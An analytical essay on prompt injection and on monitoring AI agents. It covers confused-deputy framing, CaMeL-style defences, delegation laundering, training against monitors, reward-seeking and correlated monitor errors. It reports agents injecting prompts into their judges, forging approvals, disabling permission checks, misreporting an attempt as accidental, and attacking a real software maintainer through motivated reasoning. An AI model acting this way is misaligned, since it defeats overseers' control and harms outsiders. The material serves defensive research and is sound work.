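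David C, the NCSC's technical director for platforms research, called a language model an "inherently confusable deputy" in December 2025. His paper *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a sentence in his CV that tells the model to approve it. The recruiter thinks of the CV as data, but the model receives a single stretch of text and predicts what comes next, and nothing in that process enforces a difference between data and instructions. Programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but David C thinks developers can only make a model's confusion rarer and less harmful.

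This is a good reason not to expect a guarantee from the model itself. It is little help in estimating how often a particular model will be fooled, which depends on its training and on the attacker.

Developers should therefore plan for the model to be deceived. They should ask what an attacker could do with direct access to every tool the model can use, and rely mainly on ordinary software to limit the damage. David C recommends a rule from an online discussion: when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's level. A model that reads email from strangers would then have only the tools its owner would give to strangers.

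He also recommends marking outside text as data, which makes attacks harder. He does not recommend lists of forbidden phrases, because an attacker can reword an instruction endlessly. Logs of failed tool calls may reveal an attacker who is still refining his method. If the remaining risk is too high, the job may not suit a language model. Mascellino (2026) reported in *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* that the agency was still giving similar advice in August 2026, when it urged sandboxing, oversight and tight access controls for agents.

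An assistant that pays bills has to read invoices from other companies and send money, but the rule about privileges would remove its access to the bank account as soon as it opened an invoice. To keep such an assistant useful, designers need a way to take the amount from outside text without letting that text determine who gets paid.

### The monitor as a second deputy

A monitor that approves an agent's actions may be a confusable deputy too. The argument has three premises:

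1. The monitor has authority that the agent lacks, because certain actions run only if it approves them.
2. It reads text shaped by the agent, or by an attacker who has influenced the agent.
3. It is a language model, so it cannot reliably tell evidence about an action from an instruction to approve it.

If all three are true, whoever shapes the text can sometimes steer the verdict.

Virus scanners had a related weakness because they opened files from strangers while running with high privileges. A flaw in the code that read a file could let the file's author take control of the scanner. But that weakness required a programming error, which the manufacturer could fix once someone found it, whereas a monitor can be misled while its software works as designed.

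There is evidence that this happens, at least in tests. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes the reviewer for Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. Codex works in a sandbox that limits which files and networks it can reach, and the reviewer, a second agent, decides whether Codex may act outside the sandbox. People and automated systems that attacked the reviewer found cases in which they could mislead it into approving commands the user had not authorized. OpenAI is fixing these cases but does not expect such a system ever to provide firm guarantees.

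Agents have also tried to manipulate their judges without being asked to. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes an earlier version of the model working on a coding task in which another language model judged its submissions. The judge rejected several of them, partly for good reasons and partly because of a fault in the test software. The agent then tried a simple prompt injection against the judge, and called it one in its reasoning. Anthropic thought this attempt very unlikely to fool most models. It saw fewer than ten such cases, none of them with the final version.

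An agent's motive can be harder to establish. OpenAI monitored its own coding agents and found some that addressed injected instructions to users. In one session, after an automated process had asked an agent for the time hundreds of times, the agent began to reply with messages that posed as orders, including one to delete some of the user's files. OpenAI thought this looked more like extreme confusion than a serious attempt. Critics thought the agent was trying to make the requests stop. Deleting the files would probably not have stopped the requests, which suggests that the agent was repeating something from its training, but the agent could not know what was sending them. A monitor has to cope with such text in either case, because an accidental instruction can mislead it just as a deliberate one can.

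### Limiting what a misled monitor can approve

Designers can weaken the first premise by giving the monitor less authority. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, a guide for Codex users, the reviewer answers only requests that would otherwise go to a person. It cannot enlarge the sandbox or turn on general network access. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use, 9,280 ran inside the sandbox without review, and the reviewer approved 713 of the other 720. Misleading the reviewer would therefore affect only about 7 percent of actions, but those actions reach beyond the sandbox and can do the most damage.

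The Codex design also limits the user's approval. If a user overrules a refusal, the approval covers one retry of that exact action, and the reviewer may still refuse it. This is close to Hardy's idea of attaching a permission to a particular resource. It also keeps the reviewer from treating one approval as standing permission, as auto mode's monitor sometimes did.

A monitor that can only approve or refuse gives an agent no new abilities, so in that sense a user with a misled monitor is no worse off than a user with none. But people let agents work alone for longer because a monitor is present, so they may lose more when it fails than they would have risked without it.

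Fixed rules add protection that does not depend on a model's judgement. Before Claude Code consults the monitor, it applies the user's rules about which actions to refuse and which to ask about first, according to Anthropic's configuration guide. If a rule forbids a command, no text the agent writes can get the monitor to allow it.

Auto mode also has what Anthropic calls hard denies, for actions such as sending secrets outside the company. The monitor is supposed to refuse these even if the user asked for them, so a user who wants one has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves. The monitor therefore doesn't have to judge whether the user consented, a question that caused most of the known misses. However, it still has to recognise that an action is forbidden, so a hard deny is weaker than a rule enforced by ordinary software.

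Fixed rules can also allow too much. By June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that let some shell commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules allowed a whole scripting language, which is nearly the same as allowing any command. Auto mode ignores such broad rules because they would let the most dangerous commands skip the monitor.

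A more basic limit is that rules written in advance do not reflect what the user wants today. *ScopeJudge* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 100 sessions in which agents did security work, such as looking for weaknesses in a website. The quickest way to finish each task broke a restriction the user had set. Five professional penetration testers labelled all 4,897 actions and found that 7.7 percent were violations. Eight language models then judged each action with different amounts of context. When the models were given only the action and a general policy, their median detection rate was 0.5 percent.

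### What Anthropic's monitor reads

The second premise is about which text reaches the monitor. Auto mode's monitor reads the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's prose or the results its tools return. In Anthropic's example, an agent reads a file that tells it to upload a list of passwords to a website "for validation", and the agent obeys. The monitor never reads the file, so the file's text cannot persuade it. It sees only an upload of passwords that the user did not request, which is enough reason to refuse.

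The separate detector that scans tool results reads hostile text, but it can only add a warning to the agent's context. Anthropic has therefore divided the work so that the component most exposed to an attacker's text cannot approve anything. To succeed, an injection has to get past this scan, take control of the agent and then produce an action that looks acceptable to a monitor that has not seen the injection.

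Hiding so much from the monitor could make it less accurate, but Caldwell and colleagues' results suggest that the loss is small. The table shows the detection rates for three of their eight models.

| What the model read besides the action and a general policy | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 1.6% | 0.5% |
| The user's request | 78.8% | 94.2% | 80.8% |
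| The request and earlier actions | 87.2% | 86.0% | 42.8% |
| The same, with summaries of tool results | 86.3% | 85.5% | 40.3% |
| The whole session, including the agent's reasoning | 86.2% | 84.1% | 43.6% |

The third row roughly matches what Anthropic's monitor reads. Adding tool results and reasoning barely changed detection rates and raised precision by less than three percentage points. Earlier actions raised precision for all three models, from 40 to 50 percent for GLM-5.2, but nearly halved Sonnet's detection rate.

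Auto mode's monitor ran on Sonnet 4.6 in March 2026, but it had different instructions and did different work, so its detection rate may not have fallen in the same way. However, Anthropic found that its monitor was worse at catching overeager actions when it also read the agent's prose and tool results. Anthropic suspects that a shorter record is easier to read and reduces the influence of the agent's own account on the verdict.

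Caldwell and colleagues ran each combination only once and did not test the monitor against attempts to manipulate it. Their results therefore show that hiding the text reduces accuracy only slightly on this kind of work, but not how much safety it adds.

OpenAI made a different choice for Codex, whose reviewer reads the agent's visible messages and tool results but not its hidden reasoning. The reviewer can also look things up without changing anything. It can therefore check more of what the agent relied on, but it also reads more text that an attacker may have written. In an outside test, attacks succeeded against Codex and not against auto mode, but the underlying agents differed too, so the test does not show which choice is better.

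Anthropic's filter doesn't remove everything the agent writes, because commands can also contain text. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview, instructed only to read, tried to post a comment on a website using a command that included a false note saying nothing would be posted. The system blocked the command, and the model then claimed the attempt had been an accident. The monitor still has to read such descriptions, although it is supposed to ignore them.

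The filter's main drawback is that the monitor often cannot trace the source of a value, such as the number of a job that the agent cancels. Anthropic accepted this drawback at first but has since reduced it a little by having software look up facts about code repositories for the monitor. These facts do not depend on the agent's account of them, but someone has to decide in advance which ones to collect.

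### Training models to rank instructions

Any monitor has to read something, so developers also try to weaken the third premise by training models to prioritise instructions from developers and users over anything in the data. This seems to help. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) ran the same 949 attack cases on five agents without added defences. The attacks succeeded 36.1 percent of the time against the older GPT-4.1 but never against GPT-5.5. They warn that stronger attacks adapted to the model might well succeed, since such attacks have succeeded against every leading model in large tests.

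A monitor also has a harder task than an agent that only has to ignore hostile text, because it has to use the text as evidence without obeying it. If an agent writes that the user approved a deletion, the monitor has to look for that approval in the user's own messages and check what it covers. Simply ranking the agent's sentence below the user's instructions is not enough, because the sentence may be true.

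### CaMeL: separating the plan from the data

Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published a design called CaMeL in 2025. It limits what a confused model can affect, but doesn't make the model any harder to confuse. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains how it works. A privileged model reads the user's request and writes a short program that sets out every step. A quarantined model reads untrusted text, but it has no tools and can only return values, such as a name or a date. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools.

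Suppose a user asks the agent to find Bob's address in a chat channel and send him the time of a meeting. The privileged model writes three steps: fetch the messages, have the quarantined model extract the address, and send the time to that address. A hostile message in the channel cannot add a step, because the privileged model never reads it. But the message could make the quarantined model return the attacker's address instead of Bob's.

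CaMeL deals with this second problem by labelling each value with its sources and permitted readers. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against a policy, which might forbid sending anything to an address that came from an untrusted message. That policy would also block the message to Bob if his address appears only in the channel.

CaMeL stands for "Capabilities for Machine Learning", but its labels are not quite capabilities in Hardy's sense. Hardy's token gives a program the right to use a resource, while CaMeL's label records where a value came from and who may see it. In this respect, CaMeL is closer to the provenance tracking that Rajani and colleagues studied.

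CaMeL resists attacks very well but makes the agent considerably less useful. *SecureClaw* (2026) tested an adapted version of CaMeL on AgentDojo, a standard set of tasks involving office work, banking, travel and chat. None of 629 attacks succeeded. But when there was no attack, CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 tasks, compared with 59 for SecureClaw, the rival defence that the paper introduces. CaMeL also needs more computation. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that the median AgentDojo task took 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens with CaMeL as with an undefended agent.

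Some of the lost usefulness comes from planning ahead. The privileged model has to write code that handles the tools' results before it has seen any, so Peters-Gill and colleagues had to describe the format of each result in advance. Even with these descriptions, CaMeL lowered the success rate on a set of industrial maintenance tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models. The drop was 13.4 points for the two strongest models, so it may continue to shrink as models improve. It will probably remain large for work such as debugging, where an agent has to read an error message before deciding what to do next.

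CaMeL also protects the choice of steps better than the information those steps depend on. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts it to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen. One attack that altered the screen image fooled even the strictest of the extra checks, although the designers had made those checks sensitive enough to raise many false alarms.

Labels like CaMeL's could give a monitor some of the information that Anthropic's filter removes. A label could show that a job number came from the user's own list of jobs without the monitor having to read the list. But the agent's software would have to track every value from its source to the final command, which is difficult if the agent runs programs that the tracking does not cover.

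### Successors to CaMeL

CaMeL checks its policies as each tool is called, so most of a forbidden plan may run before CaMeL detects the violation. Nikolaou and colleagues' extension, CaMeLoT, checks the plan before the first step. It converts the plan, which is written as a program, into a map of all the orders in which its steps could run. It then searches the map for a route that breaks a rule, such as a rule against disconnecting a computer from the network without the incident team's approval. If it finds one, it reports the route to the privileged model, which can add the missing approval step. The map includes some routes that could never occur, so CaMeLoT may reject safe plans.

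In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) found gaps in CaMeL's tracking. A program can reveal a secret through a step it skips. For example, if it changes a value only when an account balance is low, someone who later sees the unchanged value learns that the balance is high. CaMeL labels the values that a step changes, but not those that a skipped step would have changed. Rajani and colleagues had drawn a similar distinction between tracking copied data and tracking every influence.

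Garby and colleagues designed a small programming language in which labels follow every influence, and used Lean to prove that this tracking is correct. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, an agent written in the language was about as useful as CaMeL without its policy checks. Turning the checks on halved CaMeL's usefulness. Two of 1,296 attacks on the new agent succeeded. Correct tracking does not stop every attack by itself, because developers still have to choose the right labels and policies.

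### Delegation between agents

Large tasks often go to an orchestrator, an agent that divides the work among other agents, called subagents. Each subagent receives the orchestrator's instruction where a user's message would appear. This is a problem for a monitor that treats the user's messages as the source of authority. If a user asks for a tidy-up and the orchestrator tells a subagent to delete a shared folder, then in the subagent's session the instruction to delete looks like it came directly from the user.

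Anthropic therefore runs auto mode's monitor both before a subagent starts and after it finishes. The first check can compare the handover with the user's original words and stop it, but this depends on the monitor's judgement of what the user approved, which is its main weakness. The second check reviews everything the subagent did, in case hostile text took control of it along the way, but can only attach a warning to the results.

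Peters-Gill and colleagues showed that delegation can defeat CaMeL too. They built a system of three agents, each with its own CaMeL protection, and asked it to send a colleague a summary of job applicants. The applicant database contained a hostile instruction. The agent that read the database and the orchestrator both treated its contents as untrusted and kept to their plans. But the orchestrator put the summary into its message to the third agent, whose privileged model treated the whole message as a request from its user. The third agent sent the summary to the colleague and also emailed it to an outsider.

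Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering, because untrusted text becomes trusted when it passes from one agent to another. They proved that it is possible in any such system with at least two agents and a tool that returns untrusted data, provided users can ask for a wide enough range of tasks.

The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, resembles a parameterised query. An orchestrator sends a subagent its instruction separately from the data, which keeps its labels, and the interpreter rejects any instruction that contains text from a tool. Across five models, attacks succeeded 12.9 percent of the time without CaMeL, 0.2 percent when each agent was protected separately, and never with multi-CaMeL. Moving from separate protection to multi-CaMeL lowered the success rate on the maintenance tasks by a further 3.2 percentage points on average.

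Separate protection therefore stopped nearly all the attacks in this test, and every attack that succeeded involved laundering. The attacks may have been easier to stop because they came from a benchmark for single agents and did not target the handover. Multi-CaMeL also lets untrusted data determine which of several planned steps an agent takes, so the user's plan has to be safe whichever step the agent takes.

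An agent may produce false approvals as well as false instructions. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview tried to start another agent with permission checks turned off, but the system blocked the attempt. The model then started one with the checks on and wrote a script to approve a command when the new agent asked for permission. Separating instructions from data would not prevent this, because the script answers in the user's place. The system would need to confirm that an approval came from a person, which can be difficult when an agent controls the same keyboard input.

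## What changes when the defender trains the system it watches

A developer that discovers its agent forging approvals can train it to stop. A network administrator, by contrast, had no say in what an intruder wanted, shared nothing with him, and could not make him repeat a break-in under slightly different conditions. None of this is true of an AI developer and its agent, though the difference does not always help the developer.

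### Training on a monitor's verdict

In reinforcement learning, a grader scores each of a model's practice attempts, and training strengthens behaviour that scored well. The grader is often another language model. A developer who wants less misconduct could therefore add a monitor to the grading and lower the score of any attempt it flags.

A model that is penalized in training when the monitor raises an alarm can avoid the penalty by behaving well or by misbehaving in a way the monitor misses, and the score is the same for both. Suppose an honest attempt at a hard programming problem succeeds 20 percent of the time, while cheating always passes the tests. A success earns one point, but an alarm cancels it. If the monitor catches a share *d* of cheats, cheating earns 1 − *d* points on average, so honest work earns more only if *d* is above 80 percent. A monitor that catches 90 percent will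 at first push the model towards honesty. But if the model happens to word a few cheats in a way that the monitor catches only half the time, those cheats earn 0.5 points each on average, and training strengthens them. The developer's training process therefore tests variants against the monitor and keeps those that pass, which a virus writer had to do himself with a scanner.

Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) first demonstrated this in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior*. They studied a reasoning model that cheated on programming tasks and often wrote in its chain of thought that it was going to, so a weaker model could monitor it by reading the chain of thought. They then made the monitor's verdict part of the reward. Light pressure helped, but under heavier pressure the model kept cheating and stopped writing down its intentions.

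OpenAI's policy is to keep chains of thought away from graders during training. In 2026, a new automated check found that some graders had been given them anyway during the training of models the company had since released. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* assesses OpenAI's account of the mistake. The affected grader for GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 1.5 percent of the trajectories. OpenAI found that access to the chain of thought made no measurable difference to the grader's scores, and that its measure of monitorability stayed fairly constant over the affected training. It also reran the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and saw no effect on that measure.

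The reviewer thought this evidence removed about 80 percent of the concern. The remaining concern was about rare statements. If the model wrote about wanting power in one in a thousand of the affected trajectories, and the grader penalized it only in those, that would be about 15 in a million of all trajectories. Neither of OpenAI's tests would detect so few, but the model might still learn not to mention such aims. The reviewer argued that training runs are now so large that even this share could outweigh most published experiments on the subject. A multiplication error made the share ten times too high, which weakens the argument somewhat. The reviewer put the chance that the training had suppressed concerning statements at perhaps 3 percent, and expected that even then the chain of thought would reveal most damaging actions. The main loss would be evidence about the model's aims.

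Anthropic also accidentally exposed the chain of thought to the training signal in about 8 percent of Claude Mythos Preview's training episodes, and this was at least its second such incident, according to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*. Avoiding these accidents may not be enough, because training on a model's final answers can also change how it reasons. A model that learns from an earlier model's outputs may also inherit reasoning that is hard to monitor.

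A developer can protect a monitor by keeping its verdicts out of training. But if the developer retrains the model each time the monitor raises an alarm, and releases the first version that triggers none, the monitor has become a training signal. This still puts some pressure on the model to evade the monitor, though it is much weaker because it comes from a handful of selections instead of millions.

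### Models that learn to please the grader

Training can also teach a model to try to satisfy graders in general, which *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls reward-seeking. This is hard to detect from behaviour because a model that tries to satisfy its grader acts just like one that tries to satisfy its developer whenever the grader rewards what the developer wants.

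The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, separated the two by changing what models believed. They took two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One copy learned that graders reward a certain behaviour and developers prefer the opposite, and the other copy learned the reverse. Let *p* be the share of attempts that show the behaviour in the copy that believes graders reward it, and *q* the share in the other copy. The measure is the difference in log-odds:

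ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) − ln(*q*/(1 − *q*))

The value is positive when the model sides with the grader and negative when it sides with the developer. To check the method, the researchers trained three models, one each to please graders, users and OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified which authority each model had been trained to please.

They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run, which included no safety training. In one test, the model had promised a supervisor to be honest but could complete its task only by breaking the promise. A late version broke it 87 percent of the time if it believed that graders reward finishing the task, and 9 percent if it believed that they reward honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40 and 24 percent. The belief changed the odds of breaking the promise by a factor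 of 68 in the late version and about 2 in the earlier one. Before learning from the documents, the late version had broken its promise about 87 percent of the time, so most of the difference came from the belief that graders reward honesty, which improved its behaviour.

The tests used unreleased versions of an older model and nearly all involved programming, so the percentages are weak evidence about current products, and the direction of the change matters more. Højmark and colleagues count a monitor in everyday use as a kind of grader. If a model behaves well because it expects a monitor to approve, the developer benefits wherever the monitor is running but learns very little about what the model will do elsewhere.

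### When the monitor is a relative of the agent

Viruses and virus scanners were unrelated programs written by different people, but a monitor and the agent it watches may be two copies of one model, or versions a few months apart. Anthropic, for example, used Claude to search its records for cases where Claude had broken into outside systems. A first scan picked out 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed them. The search found the four incidents the company already knew about and no others as serious. This is fairly weak reassurance, since a search that detects only 70 percent of such incidents would still find all four about a quarter of the time.

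People worry that a monitor will be lenient towards a related model. In the extreme case, a model with bad aims might recognise the same aims in a copy of itself and decide not to report the copy. Nobody seems to have caught a monitor doing this, but there is evidence of a milder bias. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) found that models often rate an action as less risky when they have just taken it than when they see the same action without being told who took it. The bias was weaker for actions that came from another model or a person. Running the monitor in a separate session, with a neutral description of the action, should therefore remove much of the bias.

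*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested for favouritism in written accounts and found none. When the judge was the same small model as the writer, it never did better with the accounts than a judge from another family. On one task it achieved 51.5 percent of the possible improvement over a baseline, compared with 73.3 percent for the judge from the other family. But that other judge may be the more able model, and both were identifying things from text, not deciding whether to report another model.

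A shared blind spot is a more ordinary danger, and the evidence for it is better. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable, even after adjusting for the agreement expected from accuracy alone. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions they both got wrong. The overlap was larger for more accurate models and for models from the same developer or with the same architecture.

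This reduces the value of a second monitor. Suppose that two monitors each miss a share *m* of harmful actions and that the correlation between their misses is *ρ*. The share that both miss is then

*m*² + *ρm*(1 − *m*)

If two monitors each miss 10 percent of attacks, together they miss 1 percent when their mistakes are unrelated, 5.5 percent when the correlation is 0.5, and the full 10 percent when they always fail together. Giving the second monitor a different design may help less than expected. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared ordinary language models with models built to give verdicts, and found that the language models repeated nearly all of one specialised judge's confident errors. The cause is unclear, but part of it may be that the human raters who supplied the correct answers disagreed.

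OpenAI replies to these worries that its strongest models currently make the best monitors, and that it checks each trajectory several times with different monitors, including older models. It also points out that the misalignment it mostly sees is an obsession with completing the task, or seeming to. Such a model has no obvious reason to protect a copy of itself, and might work just as hard to catch misconduct if that is its task, but it might also only appear to check. Adding older models is sensible, although smaller ones trained on a current model's outputs may have picked up its faults.

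The other option is a weaker monitor with better information. In *Back to Basics*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) gave six cheap models notes from ordinary software while they judged a much stronger agent. The notes marked which steps were connected, which touched security-sensitive parts of the system and which went beyond the user's request. These techniques are old, and two come directly from intrusion detection and virus scanning. With false alarms held at 5 percent, the notes raised the detection rate of five of the six monitors by up to 19 percentage points, but the best rate the researchers highlight was only 51.8 percent. The monitors almost never overlooked the harmful step entirely when they had the notes. In most of the remaining misses, the monitor described the harm correctly but then accepted an innocent explanation or gave it too low a score. Ordinary software can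 apparently prevent many of a weak monitor's oversights, but not correct its poor judgement. A 5 percent false alarm rate is also more than ten times that of auto mode's monitor.

In an earlier version of this debate, Geer, Bace and colleagues argued in *CyberInsecurity* (2003) that the dominance of Microsoft's operating systems had created a monoculture, in which one flaw could let an attack spread to most of the world's computers. They recommended using a mix of systems. A company whose agents are all copies of one model has the same problem, as the bursts of correlated misconduct showed. Making the monitor another copy adds a problem that Geer and colleagues did not have to consider, because the flaw that causes the misconduct may also keep the monitor from noticing it. The remedy is also harder to apply, since a competitor's monitor may be weaker and has to read the company's confidential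 records, and the studies of correlated errors suggest that it would be less independent than its origin implies.

### Replaying an incident

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute tested the hacking skills of Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, by asking it to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The model had internet access, and Anthropic's usual safeguards were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

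Mythos 5 had described the maintainer as a simulated character. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) could test whether it really believed that, whereas investigators of a human break-in could only have asked the culprit. When an agent's record becomes too long, software replaces it with a summary, and the agent continues from there. The institute's researchers took the summary from just before the model submitted the code and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. They then let the model continue, while another program made up its tools' responses so that nothing reached the internet. They ran 225 replays for each of ten models, 25 at each of nine levels of added information. Separately, they asked the models direct questions about the maintainer.

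After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would be harmful and out of scope. But it kept attacking, or preparing to, in all 25 replays with 16 additions, so the true rate is probably at least 89 percent. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25. Ignorance therefore does not explain the behaviour. Asking the agent whether an action is harmful would have been a poor safeguard, because its answers did not predict what it did.

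Five of the six other models in the main comparison also frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. The sixth, Claude Opus 5.5, never attacked. The finding about the five models depends partly on what the models were asked. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the mismatch between answers and behavior was clear in just three models.

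Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of invalid argument the models gave for believing that the maintainer was simulated. For example, Mythos 5 treated a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign of a staged target, although many real developers keep one. It also argued that the project suited the exercise's theme, although it had found the project by searching for that theme. Every invalid argument supported the conclusion that allowed the attack to continue, so the researchers suspect motivated reasoning. Mythos 5 used such arguments most often, but Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 often favoured the same ones in similar proportions, so a monitor built on either of these related models might find them convincing. In a separate incident of its own, Anthropic judged that its monitor would probably not have flagged Mythos 5, because the model's invalid reasoning justified what it did.

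The institute also built 100 new scenarios to test whether the incident was a fluke. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 percent of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32 percent and Opus 4.8 in 8 percent, while Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 never did. But when GPT-5.5 held back, its reasoning mostly mentioned practical obstacles, so it might attack more often if attacking were easier.

Replays have some of the same limits as sandboxes. Astra usually stated that its tool results were fabricated. The newer Anthropic models attacked less, but they also suspected more often that they were in an alignment test, so the researchers could not tell how much of the improvement was real. The researchers had also reworded the original summary, which misleadingly described real people as simulated, so the replays did not start from the same text as the incident. They suspect that training rewarded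 conclusions that let the model finish its task, but they could not check this without details of the training. Anthropic could check it, an advantage the developer has over any outside investigator.

### Looking inside the model

A developer can also examine a model's activations while it runs. Højmark and colleagues review several results from Anthropic. In about 5 percent of sampled training episodes, Claude Opus 4.8 showed internal signs of thinking about a grader when neither the task nor its chain of thought mentioned one. When researchers suppressed Claude Fable 5's internal representation of the grader, the model's behaviour changed and its reward fell, so the representation was influencing what the model did.

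This matters more as chains of thought become less revealing. After its results with Astra, OpenAI called for auditing methods that do not rely on chains of thought. Reading a model's internal states has no precedent in intrusion detection, but it may have the same weakness as other monitoring. If a developer penalises a model whenever a probe detects a bad intention, training may favour versions whose intentions the probe cannot read.

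### The insider as a comparison

The closest match to an agent in the older literature is the dishonest employee. Besides having legitimate access, he was chosen and trained by his employer, knows the systems, and spends most of his time on real work. The comparison also covers employees who mean their employer no harm, such as one so determined to finish a job that he persuades himself the rules don't apply. If the institute's explanation is right, Mythos 5 was more like that employee than like a spy.

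But an employer has far less power over an employee than a developer has over a model. An employer cannot read employees' private notes, put them through the same temptation 225 times without their remembering it, or correct a fault in all of them at once.

Other differences favour the agent. Employees usually have a salary, a reputation and their freedom to lose, but nobody knows whether any threat would deter a model in the same way. A reward-seeking model may respond to what it thinks a grader wants, but this is more like an employee behaving while the manager is in the room. Interviews are also less useful with models than with job applicants. A dishonest applicant has to lie about what he would do and may give himself away, whereas Mythos 5 gave the right answer about the maintainer and attacked anyway.

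The most common protection against insiders is to require two people to approve anything dangerous, such as a large payment. This works because a dishonest employee cannot count on finding an accomplice, and because a colleague may notice an honest mistake. Neither reason holds very well if both approvals come from copies of one model. The second approval gives more protection if it comes from a person, from ordinary software with a fixed rule, or at least from a model with a different history.
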